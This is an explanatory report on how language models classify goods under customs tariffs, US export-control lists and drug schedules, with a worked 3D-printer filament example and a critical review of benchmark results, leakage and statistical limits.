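# How reliably language models classify items under tariff, export control and drug rules

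## How tariff, export control and drug rules sort items

Customs tariffs, export control lists and drug schedules are laws that sort items into long lists of categories, with rules for what belongs in each. The legal consequences for an item depend on its category. An importer who knows the tariff code of a shipment can look up the duty on it. An exporter who knows the control number of a machine tool can work out whether shipping it to a particular country requires a licence. A drug's schedule determines the restrictions on making, prescribing and selling it, and affects whether a person may legally possess it. Putting an item in the wrong category leads to a wrong conclusion about the law, and sometimes to penalties.

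Customs brokers, compliance officers and chemists do most of this sorting. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Customs Organization figure of more than one billion customs declarations a year. This volume explains the interest in language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Given a product description, a language model can produce a code in seconds, usually with a fluent explanation. Judging whether the code is right requires knowing how the categories work.

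### The Harmonized System

The Harmonized System (HS) is the international nomenclature for traded goods. The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, maintains it. According to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs on the HS, which covers over 98% of merchandise in international trade.

The HS has 21 sections at its top level, each covering a broad family of goods such as textiles or machinery. The World Customs Organization counts 97 chapters below them, divided into headings and then into more than 5,000 subheadings. An item's code shows its chapter, heading and subheading, but not its section. In the HS code 3916.90, 39 is the chapter on plastics, 39.16 is the heading (United States documents drop the dot and write 3916), and all six digits together give the subheading. Every country that uses the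 system uses the same six-digit codes.

After the six shared digits, countries can add their own. The United States adds four to make a ten-digit HTS code, named after its Harmonized Tariff Schedule. Canada also uses ten digits but divides goods differently. For example, it leaves subheading 3916.90 whole, while the United States splits it into four lines, one of them for racket strings. The United States also has a chapter 99, outside the shared nomenclature, for provisions that apply on top of the ordinary HTS code, so the ordinary code alone does not always determine the duty. The White House's *Annex* (2026) added headings to that chapter from 24 July 2026 that depend on where a product comes from. One covers products of Algeria, except those described in a series of other headings.

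The headings are short, and much of the law is in the binding legal notes at the start of each section and chapter. These notes define terms, set numerical limits, decide between headings when goods fit more than one, and exclude goods that belong elsewhere. For example, Note 2 to Chapter 39, the plastics chapter, lists 25 lettered exclusions, from certain waxes to wall coverings, and gives the correct heading or chapter for most of them.

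The WCO publishes Explanatory Notes, five volumes that give the official interpretation of the Harmonized System. Its Harmonized System Committee decides classification questions and settles disputes between countries. An importer can also ask the national customs authority for a ruling, an official written decision on how a particular product is classified.

Six General Rules of Interpretation (GRI) govern how to get from a product to a code. The Swiss Federal Office for Customs and Border Security's *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System* (2013) gives the full text, which in plainer words comes to this:

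1. The wording of the headings and of the section and chapter notes decides. The titles of sections and chapters are there for convenience and have no legal force. The rules that follow apply only where the headings and notes do not require something else.
2. A heading for an article also covers the article unfinished, if it already has the essential character of the finished thing, and covers it in pieces for assembly. A heading for a material also covers mixtures containing that material.
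3. If two or more headings still seem to fit, (a) the most specific description wins. If that fails, (b) a mixture, composite article or retail set goes with the component that gives it its essential character. If that fails too, (c) the heading that comes last in numerical order wins.
4. Goods that fit nowhere go with the goods they most resemble.
5. Fitted cases, such as camera cases and violin cases, go with what they hold. So does ordinary packing, although the rule is not binding for packing clearly suitable for repeated use.
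6. Only after choosing the heading does one choose the subheading, by the same method, comparing only subheadings at the same level.

The order in which the tariff rules apply matters more than any single rule. For a product made of several materials, a classifier asks which material gives it its essential character, under Rule 3(b), only if the headings, the notes and the test of specificity have all failed to settle the question. Similarly, under Rule 6, a subheading that describes the product perfectly is irrelevant if its heading doesn't cover the product.

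### A worked example: filament for 3D printers

PLA, short for poly(lactic acid), is a plastic that many 3D printers melt and lay down in layers. It is sold as a round thread, commonly 1.75 mm thick, wound on a reel. The thread does not belong in subheading 3907.70, even though someone who searches the tariff for the material will find that the subheading's entire text is "Poly(lactic acid)".

Under Rule 1, classification starts with the heading. Subheading 3907.70 belongs to heading 39.07, which covers polyesters and several other groups of polymers only "in primary forms" (Canada Border Services Agency, *Plastics and Articles Thereof*, 2025). Note 6 to Chapter 39, in the World Customs Organization's text, limits the legal meaning of that phrase to liquids and pastes, and to irregular blocks and bulk forms such as lumps, powders, granules and flakes. PLA pellets on their way to a filament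 factory meet that definition, but the finished filament is a continuous thread of even thickness, so it cannot be classified under heading 39.07 or subheading 3907.70.

The other candidate is heading 39.16, which covers "Monofilament of which any cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm" as well as rods, sticks and profile shapes, all of plastics. A monofilament is a single solid strand, and 1.75 mm exceeds the threshold. "Plastics" is also a defined term, which under Note 1 means the materials of headings 39.01 to 39.14 that heat, pressure or some other external influence can form into a lasting shape. PLA is one of those materials, so it is still a plastic when it is no longer in a primary form. The heading allows surface working but no other working, and ordinary filament has had neither.

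The definition of plastics excludes textile materials, and the textile section has its own monofilament headings, so the filament could also fall under one of those. Note 1(g) to Section XI, which Statistics Canada's *Canadian Export Classification* reproduces, excludes plastic monofilament thicker than 1 mm and refers it to Chapter 39. Heading 54.04, as worded in *Man-made filaments; strip and the like of man-made textile materials* from Samoa's Ministry of Customs and Revenue, covers synthetic monofilament above a certain weight per length if no cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm. A 0.8 mm strand of the same polymer would therefore be a candidate for a textile heading. None of the remaining exclusions in Chapter 39 applies to the 1.75 mm filament.

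That leaves a single heading, so Rules 2 to 4 are not needed. The next step, under Rule 6, is to choose among three subheadings: polymers of ethylene, polymers of vinyl chloride, and other plastics. PLA is neither of the first two, so its six-digit code is 3916.90, a residual category, which covers whatever the more specific categories do not. The reel would ordinarily be classified with the filament under Rule 5, as packing.

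An American importer must classify the filament further, using the national tariff published by the United States International Trade Commission (USITC). This tariff first divides 3916.90 into acrylic polymers and "other". It divides that "other" into racket strings and a second "other", which it divides into monofilament and a third "other". The filament's full code is 3916.90.30.00.

An official ruling on a comparable product supports the result. Nylon, like PLA, has its own line among the primary forms, but HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, placed a nylon monofilament in heading 3916 in *Information for ruling 600013909*, citing Rule 1.

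The mistake would not have changed the ordinary duty under the American tariff as it stood in August 2025, because both 3907.70.00 and 3916.90.30 carried a general rate of 6.5%. The importer would have declared the wrong unit, though, since goods are measured in kilograms under the first code and in metres under the second. Both lines were duty-free in Canada's 2025 tariff. But in the American list, the rate was 3.1% for racket strings, a close neighbour, and 5.8% for the last "other" line. A test that measures the share of wrong codes therefore does not measure the amount of wrongly paid duty.

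Zhang and colleagues use the same filament as an example and reach the same heading, which they attribute to a "strict form-priority architecture" in the notes to Chapter 39. The conclusion is right, but the description is a little loose. The ranking of form above material comes from the words "in primary forms" in heading 39.07 and their definition in Note 6. No note in the chapter states it as a general rule, and heading 39.16 itself divides goods by material. Someone who remembered only the description could not tell where primary form ends. Zhang and colleagues' own system looks up the chapter notes as part of its procedure, but it still chose 3907.70.

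Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that classification is hard because several kinds of rule apply to one product at once, not because there is too much text. The tariff notes and Explanatory Notes fill a few thousand pages at most, which is little for a computer. The paper counts at least six recurring considerations: what the product is made of, its form and stage of processing, what it is for, which component gives a composite its essential character, whether it is a part or a whole, and whether a specific heading applies instead of a residual one. A model that considers only the material will give the filament a real code and a plausible reason for it, even if the code is wrong.

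### The Commerce Control List and the drug schedules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology that may need a licence for export from the United States. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first character is a digit from 0 to 9 for the subject category. The second is a letter for the product group, which is one of equipment and components, test and production equipment, materials, software, or technology. In 3A001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The remaining digits identify the entry, which describes the item largely by its technical characteristics. An item that falls under the regulations but fits no entry is EAR99 and usually needs no licence, although it may need one for an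 embargoed destination or a prohibited use. Exporters may classify their own products, ask the manufacturer, or request an official classification from BIS.

The United States sorts controlled substances into five schedules. Congress wrote the first lists into the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has since added, removed and moved many substances by regulation. According to DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules*, a substance's schedule depends on whether it has an accepted medical use in the United States, how likely people are to abuse it, and how likely abuse is to cause dependence. Schedule I has the strictest criteria and covers substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Schedule V consists mostly of preparations with small amounts of certain narcotics. Each schedule is mainly a list of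 names, but the published lists leave out many salts, isomers and derivatives that the law may also control, and the Act covers some close chemical relatives that are on no list. A company that is unsure about a compound can write to DEA's Drug and Chemical Evaluation Section for an official determination.

### What the three have in common

All three regimes have exceptions, defined terms, numerical thresholds, cross-references, residual categories and frequent amendments, and these tend to occur together. For example, Note 8 to Chapter 39 defines "tubes, pipes and hoses" for heading 39.17. Under that note, a hollow plastic channel with a rectangular bore more than one and a half times as long as it is wide is a profile shape, which belongs to heading 39.16, although most people would call it a pipe. Sausage casings are an exception. A product sheet that says only "rectangular plastic pipe"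 does not give the measurements needed to classify the item.

In drug law, a product's schedule can depend on how much of a substance it contains. Codeine itself is in Schedule II, but a product with no more than 90 milligrams per dosage unit can be in Schedule III, and a cough preparation with no more than 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres can be in Schedule V. The DEA also keeps a separate list of exempt chemical preparations. Export control entries have their own technical limits and notes, and the regulations define phrases such as "specially designed" at length.

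Residual categories are harder to apply than they look, because "other" is correct only when nothing more specific applies. Justifying it requires ruling out every neighbouring category. EAR99 works the same way. It is the label left over after a search of the whole Commerce Control List, so a classifier who missed the relevant entry will choose the same label as one who checked every entry and found no match. The drug schedules have no "other" category. A substance that falls outside every list and every rule about related chemicals is not a controlled substance, but establishing that takes the same exhaustive check.

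Amendments to these rules range from small to large. On 1 July 2026 the United States split its tariff line for Brussels sprouts into certified organic and other, according to the USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026). Two new codes replaced 0704.20.0000, and a model that had learned the tariff from earlier text would lack them. The international system changes in larger steps, every five or six years. The World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* lists 299 sets of changes for the next edition, creating 428 subheadings and deleting 172. The DEA last updated its general reference lists in August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that the ECCN a manufacturer gives them may since have changed.

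One of the changes for 2028 is a new heading, 21.07, for dietary supplements, which have long caused disputes over whether they are food or medicine. The Harmonized System Committee and the member countries had to decide whether supplements should have their own heading, but a customs officer classifying a jar of capsules in 2027 has to apply the existing headings, however badly they suit the product. Similarly, a chemist may ask whether a compound falls within Schedule I, while the DEA may have to consider whether it should. Measuring how reliably language models classify items means testing only how they apply the existing rules. Their answers can be checked, at least in principle, against a legal text and the judgment of an official able to interpret it. Deciding what the rules should be involves judgments about health, trade and security that can't be checked this way.

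### Terms from machine learning

A language model can attempt any of these classifications using only the product description and what it learned in training. Developers can give it more help in several ways.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, such as thousands of product descriptions paired with their official codes. This changes the model itself, and what the model learns is only as current as the examples.

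Retrieval uses a search program to find relevant legal text or past rulings and supplies them to the model along with the question. The model itself stays the same, so only the stored documents need updating when the tariff changes. However, the search can miss the passage that matters. The filament's classification depends on the definition of "primary forms", which mentions neither PLA nor printing, so a search on the words of the product description may not find it.

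An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools such as search. It might look up a heading, find an undefined phrase, search for the definition and revise its first answer. The model usually selects its next step, but in Zhang and colleagues' design, engineers set the sequence of steps in advance, following the levels of the tariff, and the model does a narrow task at each step.

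To measure any of these systems, a researcher needs an answer key, the set of codes that the test treats as correct. The strictest common score is exact-match accuracy, the share of items for which every digit or character of the predicted code agrees with the key. If the key for the filament is 3916.90.30.00, a system that answers 3916.90.50.00 has the right chapter, heading and subheading but scores zero, the same as if it had chosen a code for an unrelated product. For that reason, many tests also report the share correct at six digits or at four, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many digits it covers. Some tests also report top-3 accuracy, the share of items for which the correct code is among the system's first three suggestions, which is useful to a broker who will read all three and choose but not to an importer whose software files the first one automatically.

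## Tests against official customs rulings

Researchers can measure how often a model picks the right tariff code by testing it on products from customs rulings, whose codes are already settled. United States Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that enforces the tariff at the border, publishes its rulings in a free database, the Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS). Each ruling describes a product, gives its HTS code and explains the choice. *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024) found 215,474 searchable rulings there. Hired experts could label products instead, but they cost money and their opinions do not bind CBP.

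Importers who are sure of a code have little reason to ask for a ruling, so the database has a larger share of disputed or hard-to-classify goods than ordinary trade does. This probably makes a model's score on rulings lower than it would be on routine shipments. The descriptions have the opposite effect, because the importers, lawyers and officials who write them know which facts determine the code. A ruling on the rectangular plastic pipe from the previous section would include the measurements missing from the product sheet.

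The rulings and their answers are also public, so a model may have read them in training. A test would then partly measure memory, a problem known as leakage. Models with search tools may also find the answers during the test. *HSCodeComp* (2025), a test on online shop listings, prints a log in which an agent classifying a men's polyester T-shirt includes the address of the rulings site in its search query. This is sensible research when the answer key comes from elsewhere, but in a test made from rulings, the same query could return the answer.

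### ATLAS

The fullest test of language models against rulings comes from Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*. Both work at Flexify.AI, a company with its own tariff tool. They collected 18,731 CROSS rulings covering 2,992 HTS codes, held back 200 for the final test and 200 more for checks during development, and trained a model, also called ATLAS, on 18,254 others. (That leaves 77 rulings unaccounted for.)

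The collection covers only 22 of the tariff's 97 ordinary chapters, according to the list in Yuvraj and Devarakonda's workshop version of February 2026. Machinery, knitted clothing and plastics make up just over half the rulings, and there are none on food, footwear, toys or woven clothing. In the workshop version, Yuvraj and Devarakonda present the work as focused on semiconductors, but the collection has more than twice as many rulings on knitted clothing as on electrical machinery.

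A ruling is a long legal letter, so Yuvraj and Devarakonda used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn each one into a short product description, a line of reasoning and a code. The model saw the whole ruling, including the code, before it wrote the description, so it could have carried over wording that points to the answer. It could also have left out the fact that decides the case, and the one test item printed in the workshop version suggests that it did.

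The item's description is "Silicon wafers, partially processed, used for semiconductor fabrication." The correct code is 3818.00.00.00, which covers chemical elements doped for use in electronics. Doping means adding traces of another element to change how a material conducts. ATLAS chose this code and gave doping as the reason. GPT-5-Thinking chose a code for finished integrated circuits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a general chemical category. Yuvraj and Devarakonda fault Gemini for ignoring the doping, but the printed description does not mention it. Elsewhere, the same paper gives wafers that have circuit patterns but have not been cut or packaged as an example of heading 8542, and "partially processed" fits those just as well. If the models were given only this wording, ATLAS was right partly because it had learned what such rulings usually concern.

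The starting point for ATLAS was LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Fine-tuning took it through the training examples five times. For a description $x$ and a target text made of pieces $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each piece of the target, given the description and the pieces before it. In the training format the code comes first and the reasoning second. A model that learns this format writes its code before any of its written reasoning, so the reasoning can justify the code but can't improve it. The explanation is also much longer than ten digits, which means that most of the sum measures how well the model imitates GPT-4o-mini's prose.

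Yuvraj and Devarakonda suggest a later stage of reinforcement learning, which they did not try. It would give a reward of 1 for a fully correct code, 0.6 for six correct digits and −1 for anything else. As written, that scheme would penalise the model as heavily for passing a hard item to a person as for giving a wrong code.

They ran the comparison in September 2025, so these are results for 2025 models:

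| Model | All ten digits correct | First six digits correct | Average leading digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 40.0% (80 items) | 57.5% (115) | 6.30 |
| GPT-5-Thinking (OpenAI) | 25.0% (50) | 55.5% (111) | 5.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 13.5% (27) | 31.0% (62) | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% (5) | 26.5% (53) | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, before fine-tuning | 2.1% (3) | 20.7% (29) | 3.31 |
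| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI, open model) | 1.5% (3) | 8.0% (16) | 2.58 |

The best of these models gave the wrong ten-digit code for three out of five products, so an importer would have had to check the answers before filing them.

The fine-tuned model, ATLAS, gained most of its advantage over GPT-5-Thinking in the last four digits, which are specific to the United States. Once ATLAS had the right subheading, it completed the code correctly in 80 of 115 cases (70%), compared with 50 of 111 (45%) for GPT-5-Thinking. Yuvraj and Devarakonda offer a similar interpretation, that large commercial models already handle the shared international structure fairly well and training on rulings adds the national detail. If so, looking up the few national lines under the right subheading might close part of the gap without fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

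Price matters less than accuracy in comparing the models. At September 2025 rates, Yuvraj and Devarakonda estimate that classifying a thousand products costs $3.30 with GPT-5-Thinking, $5.50 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.70 with ATLAS. Even the most expensive model costs about half a cent per product, very little compared with the cost of a wrong declaration.

### How much 200 items can show

With 200 test items, some of the differences in the table could be luck. If a model scores a proportion $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen items, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For ATLAS at ten digits that is

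$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 200} \approx 0.035,$$

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of about 33% to 47%. The range for GPT-5-Thinking is about 19% to 31%. The ranges do not overlap, so ATLAS's lead at ten digits is very unlikely to be chance.

The test shows no clear difference between ATLAS and GPT-5-Thinking at six digits, although Yuvraj and Devarakonda report that ATLAS leads at both levels. At six digits, ATLAS had 115 right and GPT-5-Thinking had 111. The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point lead for GPT-5-Thinking to a 12-point lead for ATLAS.

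This arithmetic assumes a random sample. The 2025 preprint by Yuvraj and Devarakonda describes one, but the later workshop version reports exactly the same scores for a sample stratified across chapters with varied and ambiguous rulings, such as 84, 85 and 90. If the workshop version is right, the scores apply to a chosen mix of chapters and are less representative of the whole collection.

The test also has a bias that error bars don't measure. The collection has about six rulings per code on average, and 21 per code for knitted clothing, so many test items probably closely resemble rulings in the training set, which helps ATLAS but not its competitors. A fairer split would put older rulings in the training set and newer ones in the test set.

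Some of the scores for the weaker models look unreliable. The table lists LLaMA-3.3-70B's three correct answers as 2.1% and its 29 correct six-digit answers as 20.7%. Both percentages fit a total of 140 items rather than 200, and neither version of the paper explains what happened to the other 60. If the model failed on those, its six-digit score falls to 14.5%.

Gemini's numbers are odd in a different way. An average of 2.92 leading digits over 200 items makes 584 correct digits in all. The 27 perfect codes account for 270 of them, and the 35 codes that were right to six digits but not to ten account for at least 210 more. That leaves at most 104 digits for the remaining 138 items, less than one each. GPT-OSS-120B, a far weaker model at six digits, got about two leading digits right on its misses, which is the length of a chapter number. It would be strange for Gemini to find the exact subheading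 for 31% of products and then get even the first digit wrong on many of the others. A likelier explanation is that a good number of its replies contained no readable code and scored zero. Yuvraj and Devarakonda do not report how many replies were blank or malformed, so the 31% may partly measure formatting. (Their abstract also puts ATLAS 27.5 points ahead of Gemini. The gap is 26.5 at both levels.)

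### No comparable score for 2026 models

There are no scores on ruling-based tests for the general-purpose models in use at the end of 2026. Zhang and colleagues, writing in May 2026, knew of the CROSS test set but tested their own system on HSCodeComp's shop listings. Newer models would very probably beat the 2025 figures, but by an unknown margin, so GPT-5-Thinking's 25% and 55.5% do not show how well current models perform.

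The closest thing to a newer result comes from an undated advertisement, the web page *Tariff Classification That's Actually Accurate*. In it, Harmonize claims 96.5% ten-digit accuracy on the "Atlas Benchmark", presumably the same 200 rulings. The company also says that every classification comes with citations from CROSS. Unless Harmonize hid the test rulings from its tool, the tool could have found the ruling that contained the answer. Finding an existing ruling on the same product is useful, and a careful broker would do the same. But the score would then measure how well the tool finds rulings, and would reveal little about how well it classifies products that CBP has never ruled on.

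Leakage is also harder to avoid now than it was in 2025. Yuvraj and Devarakonda put their dataset online, so the training data of later models may include the test descriptions alongside their codes. A test of a current model could avoid leakage by using rulings that CBP issued after the model's training ended and blocking access to the rulings site.

### Earlier tests

Judy's December 2024 study compared four commercial and official classification tools. Judy drew 100 of the 215,474 rulings at random and split those that covered more than one product, which gave 103 items. GPT-4o extracted a name, a description and the official code for each item, and the tools received only the name and description.

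Judy reports that Tarifflo, a tool that combines machine learning with newer AI, got 91 items right at ten digits. Avalara got 82 right and Zonos got 45. The fourth tool, a World Customs Organization prototype called BACUDA, produces only six-digit codes and got 13 right. The percentages for Tarifflo, Zonos and BACUDA imply 102 scored items, not 103, which makes little difference.

Judy has a stake in the result. The paper gives a Tarifflo address, and TechBuzz News (2025) names Bryce Judy as the company's co-founder. Tarifflo, the winning tool, also cites relevant rulings with each classification, and Judy does not report blocking its access to the test rulings. It may therefore have had access to the correct answers during the test, as Harmonize's tool may have.

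Avalara's answers came from licensed professionals working with AI assistance, who took days to weeks, while Tarifflo took about 30 seconds per item. The professionals disagreed with CBP on about a fifth of the items. Some of those disagreements may come from descriptions that GPT-4o had condensed too far, but a score of 100% still seems unrealistic for descriptions of this kind. The gap between Avalara and Tarifflo, nine items in about a hundred, could be due to chance. Zonos did much worse at ten digits, but it got the chapter right for 93 items, so most of its errors were in the later digits.

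*Automatic Product Classification in International Trade* (Marra de Artiñano, Riottini Depetris and Volpe Martincus, 2023), an older Inter-American Development Bank working paper, has no apparent commercial tie and uses a different kind of answer key. Its descriptions of agricultural products came from customs authorities, the United States Department of Agriculture and other public agencies. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, classified 60% to 90% of them correctly, depending on how many digits counted. The 2026 journal version reports accuracy of about 80% at six digits and above 90% at chapter level for the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, which were both already old when the article came out.

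GPT-4 scored 80% at six digits, while the much newer GPT-5-Thinking scored 55.5% on ATLAS, but this gap reflects differences between the tests more than between the models. The tests have hardly any goods in common, since ATLAS contains none of the food chapters. The agencies' descriptions used to test GPT-4 also cover products in general, while the rulings in ATLAS cover only products that someone thought worth asking about.

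Marra de Artiñano and colleagues also found that traditional machine-learning classifiers did well on the dataset they were trained on and far worse on any other, while language models performed consistently across all of them. ATLAS is also a language model, but a specialised one, and Yuvraj and Devarakonda tested it only on rulings from the same collection as its training data. It is not known whether it would keep its lead on a broker's ordinary invoices.

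### The customs broker examination

CBP also sets an exam for people who want a customs broker's licence, and publishes the questions and answers afterwards. The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 75%, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Pledges Improvements to Broker License Exam*. It covers classification along with valuation, trade agreements, bonds, penalties and other topics. Most human candidates fail. CBP put the pass rate for April 2026 at 22%, according to International Trade Today's *CBP Reports 22% April Broker Exam Pass Rate Amid Answer Recording Issues* (2026).

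Every available AI score on this examination comes from the company that sells the tool. Thomson Reuters, in *Your ONESOURCE platform just got smarter*, reports that its research tool passed all six public examinations of the past three years, with a mean score above 84% over 18 runs. KYG Trade, in *KYG's AI Assistant "Kay" Passed the October 2025 U.S. Customs Brokers License Exam*, claims 93% on a single examination. Both figures cover the whole examination, so a tool could get many of the classification questions wrong and still pass comfortably.

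Gaia Dynamics (2025) tested classification alone and reports 15 correct answers out of 15 on the April 2025 paper. With so few questions, a system with a true accuracy of 82% would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

Harmonize reports a score of 22 out of 22 on classification questions from two papers, and is unusually open about how it reached that score. Its first version scored 15 in September 2025. The developers studied the questions it had missed and changed the system, which then scored 19 in December. They repeated the process and scored 22 in February 2026. They changed the product itself rather than adding patches for particular questions. Even so, by the third round they had used these questions to develop the system, so a perfect score on them does not predict the score on new ones. Harmonize also acknowledges that choosing among four options is easier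 than producing a code without any, and that real importers send vague descriptions like "plastic part".

The same post lists Gaia Dynamics at 100% and KYG Trade at 93% on those 22 questions. The two companies had advertised the same percentages for other sets of questions, which is a reason to be wary of the comparison.

The only published result for a general-purpose model comes from KYG Trade's comparison run on the October 2025 paper. The model, which KYG Trade did not name but called one of the top commercial models, scored 60% and failed.

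## Tests on online shop listings labelled by experts

Few traded goods get a ruling, and many reach customs with only a seller's description. *HSCodeComp*, the test whose search log appeared in the previous section, uses such descriptions. It has 632 products from a large online shopping platform, and a system has to give the ten-digit HTS code for each. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, released it as a preprint in October 2025, and a revised version came out in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026.

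A listing consists of a title, a table of attributes, the shop's own category, a price and a photograph. Sellers write listings to attract buyers, so they leave out facts that customs needs and include many it doesn't. Some listings contain contradictions. One T-shirt is listed for men and women in its title but only for "Men" in its attributes. The attributes also list the fabric as broadcloth, which is normally woven, and the method as "Knit". Knitted and woven clothing belong to different chapters of the tariff, and the last digits of a T-shirt's code depend on whether it is for men or women.

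The products cover 27 chapters and 352 HTS codes. They include footwear, toys and woven clothing, which ATLAS lacks, but neither test includes food. The researchers sampled listings by sales volume, then dropped any that shared both a shop category and a code with one they had already chosen. This stops a few popular products from dominating the test, but it also means the scores are not those a platform would get on its actual orders, where the same easy product may come up thousands of times.

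### The answer key and the 95% human score

The answer key comes from 26 classification specialists with more than five years' experience on average. Two of them worked on each listing independently. They read the product's web page, picked out the relevant features and searched CROSS for a ruling on a similar product. According to the preprint, they very rarely found one. When they didn't, they applied the tariff rules themselves. In either case, they checked on a tariff website that the code existed. If the two codes matched, the researchers accepted the answer. If not, a senior specialist decided, and the researchers discarded the listing when neither code was acceptable.

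Because matching rulings are so scarce, leakage through CROSS is much less of a problem here than in a test made from rulings.

To check the answer key, another senior specialist reclassified a random 10% of the 632 listings and disagreed with 2% of the codes, which is one disagreement in about 63 listings. That result is compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from almost zero to about 8.5%. The researchers do not say whether this specialist could see the existing codes or how often the first two annotators disagreed. The dataset card for *HSCodeComp* gives "inter-annotator agreement" as above 98%, which seems to come from the same check.

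The best system in the test scored 46.8%, which the researchers compare with 95.0% for human experts. They give no method for the human figure in the preprint, the ACL version or the dataset card, so it is unclear who took the test, how many listings they classified, or whether they had the product's web page, as the annotators did. The re-check would have given 98%, so the human figure can't simply be its result.

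Whatever its origin, the 95% probably measures agreement among specialists who follow the same procedure, after the researchers had removed the listings nobody could settle. That is an easier standard than agreement with a customs authority. In Judy's study, the licensed professionals behind Avalara's answers matched CBP on only about four products in five. The *HSCodeComp* researchers also put the cost of expert annotation at $1.38 per listing, based on $34 an hour. That pays for less than two and a half minutes, which is little time to read a web page, search the rulings and work through the legal notes. The experts may well have beaten the 2025 models, but the 48-point gap is not a reliable measure of their lead.

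### Scores by number of digits

The researchers tested 14 models without tools, six open-source agent frameworks running GPT-5, and three commercial research agents. The best result came from SmolAgents, an open-source framework, with GPT-5 and the product photographs. The table compares it with GPT-5 working alone from the same text and photographs. An answer that is right to six digits must also be right to four, so dividing each score by the one above it gives the share of answers that stayed right at the next step:

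$$P(\text{right at level } k \mid \text{right at level } k-1) = \frac{A_k}{A_{k-1}},$$

where $A_k$ is the accuracy at level $k$.

| Digits | GPT-5 alone | Stayed right from level above | SmolAgents with GPT-5 | Stayed right from level above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chapter) | 82.1% | | 82.1% | |
| 4 (heading) | 70.9% | 86.3% | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| 6 (subheading) | 60.0% | 84.6% | 62.4% | 86.6% |
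| 8 | 41.5% | 69.1% | 52.4% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 70.6% | 46.8% | 89.4% |

Search made almost no difference to the choice of chapter, heading or subheading, but it helped with the last four digits, which are set nationally. When the subheading was right, GPT-5 alone completed the code correctly 49% of the time and the agent 75% of the time. If the agent had kept its six-digit score but completed codes only as often as GPT-5 alone, it would have scored 30.4%. So roughly nine-tenths of its 17.6-point advantage comes from the last four digits.

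This supports Yuvraj and Devarakonda's view that large models mostly lack the national detail. An agent can easily look up the lines under a subheading, but a search engine helps less with deciding whether a product belongs there, which requires working out what the product is and which notes apply. The same pattern appears in weaker models without tools. OpenAI's o3-mini found the right chapter for 77% of the products and the right ten-digit code for 1.3%.

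The other frameworks running GPT-5 scored between 26% and 41% at ten digits. The commercial agents had no programming interface, so the researchers entered 49 listings by hand. Google's Gemini Deep Research got 20 right, Manus got 15 and Grok DeepSearch got 13, compared with 21 for SmolAgents. SmolAgents got only one more listing right than Gemini Deep Research, but the researchers conclude that open-source agents do better than commercial ones.

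The ACL version gives the share of products in each shop category that no system classified correctly. Weighted by category size, these shares average about 35% across the whole test. Either those products are very hard to classify, or their listings lack a necessary fact, or some of the codes in the answer key are wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of the codes are wrong. The next section covers this dispute.

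### Changes to the agents

The researchers then changed the agents one feature at a time. All the runs below used GPT-5, and the scores are for ten digits.

| Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tariff text | SmolAgents, with photographs | 46.8% | 36.7% |
| Remove the rulings database | SmolAgents, with photographs | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| Add written decision rules | SmolAgents, with photographs | 46.8% | 43.8% |
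| Add written decision rules | Aworld | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Add written decision rules | WebSailor | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Add photographs | SmolAgents | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| Let the agent open web pages | SmolAgents | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Ask for no reasoning before searching | WebSailor | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Ask the agent to review its own work | SmolAgents | 42.7% | 42.6% |

Each score has a margin of error of about four points. Comparisons on the same listings are somewhat more precise, but differences of a point or less are too small to be meaningful here. For example, the agent classified four fewer of the 632 listings correctly when it opened web pages. The researchers' explanation, that long pages make the useful facts hard to find, may be right, but four listings are little evidence for it.

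Removing the tariff text lowered the score most, by either 10 or 7 points. The layout of the ACL table leaves it unclear whether to compare with the run that scored 46.8% or the one that scored 43.8%. Removing the rulings made little difference according to the table, which fits the annotators' experience of rarely finding a relevant ruling. However, the text beside the table puts that loss at 4.6 points, which contradicts the table's figures.

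The written decision rules paraphrase the six General Rules of Interpretation and give examples. Adding them did not clearly help any agent, and the ACL version concludes that agents struggle to combine abstract rules with noisy listings. But there are simpler explanations. The official rules very probably appeared many times in GPT-5's training data, so a paraphrase adds little. The paraphrase is also inaccurate in places. For example, it illustrates Rule 2 with a plastic cup that has a metal base and classifies the cup by its original material, but in the official rules, Rule 3 governs articles made of two materials.

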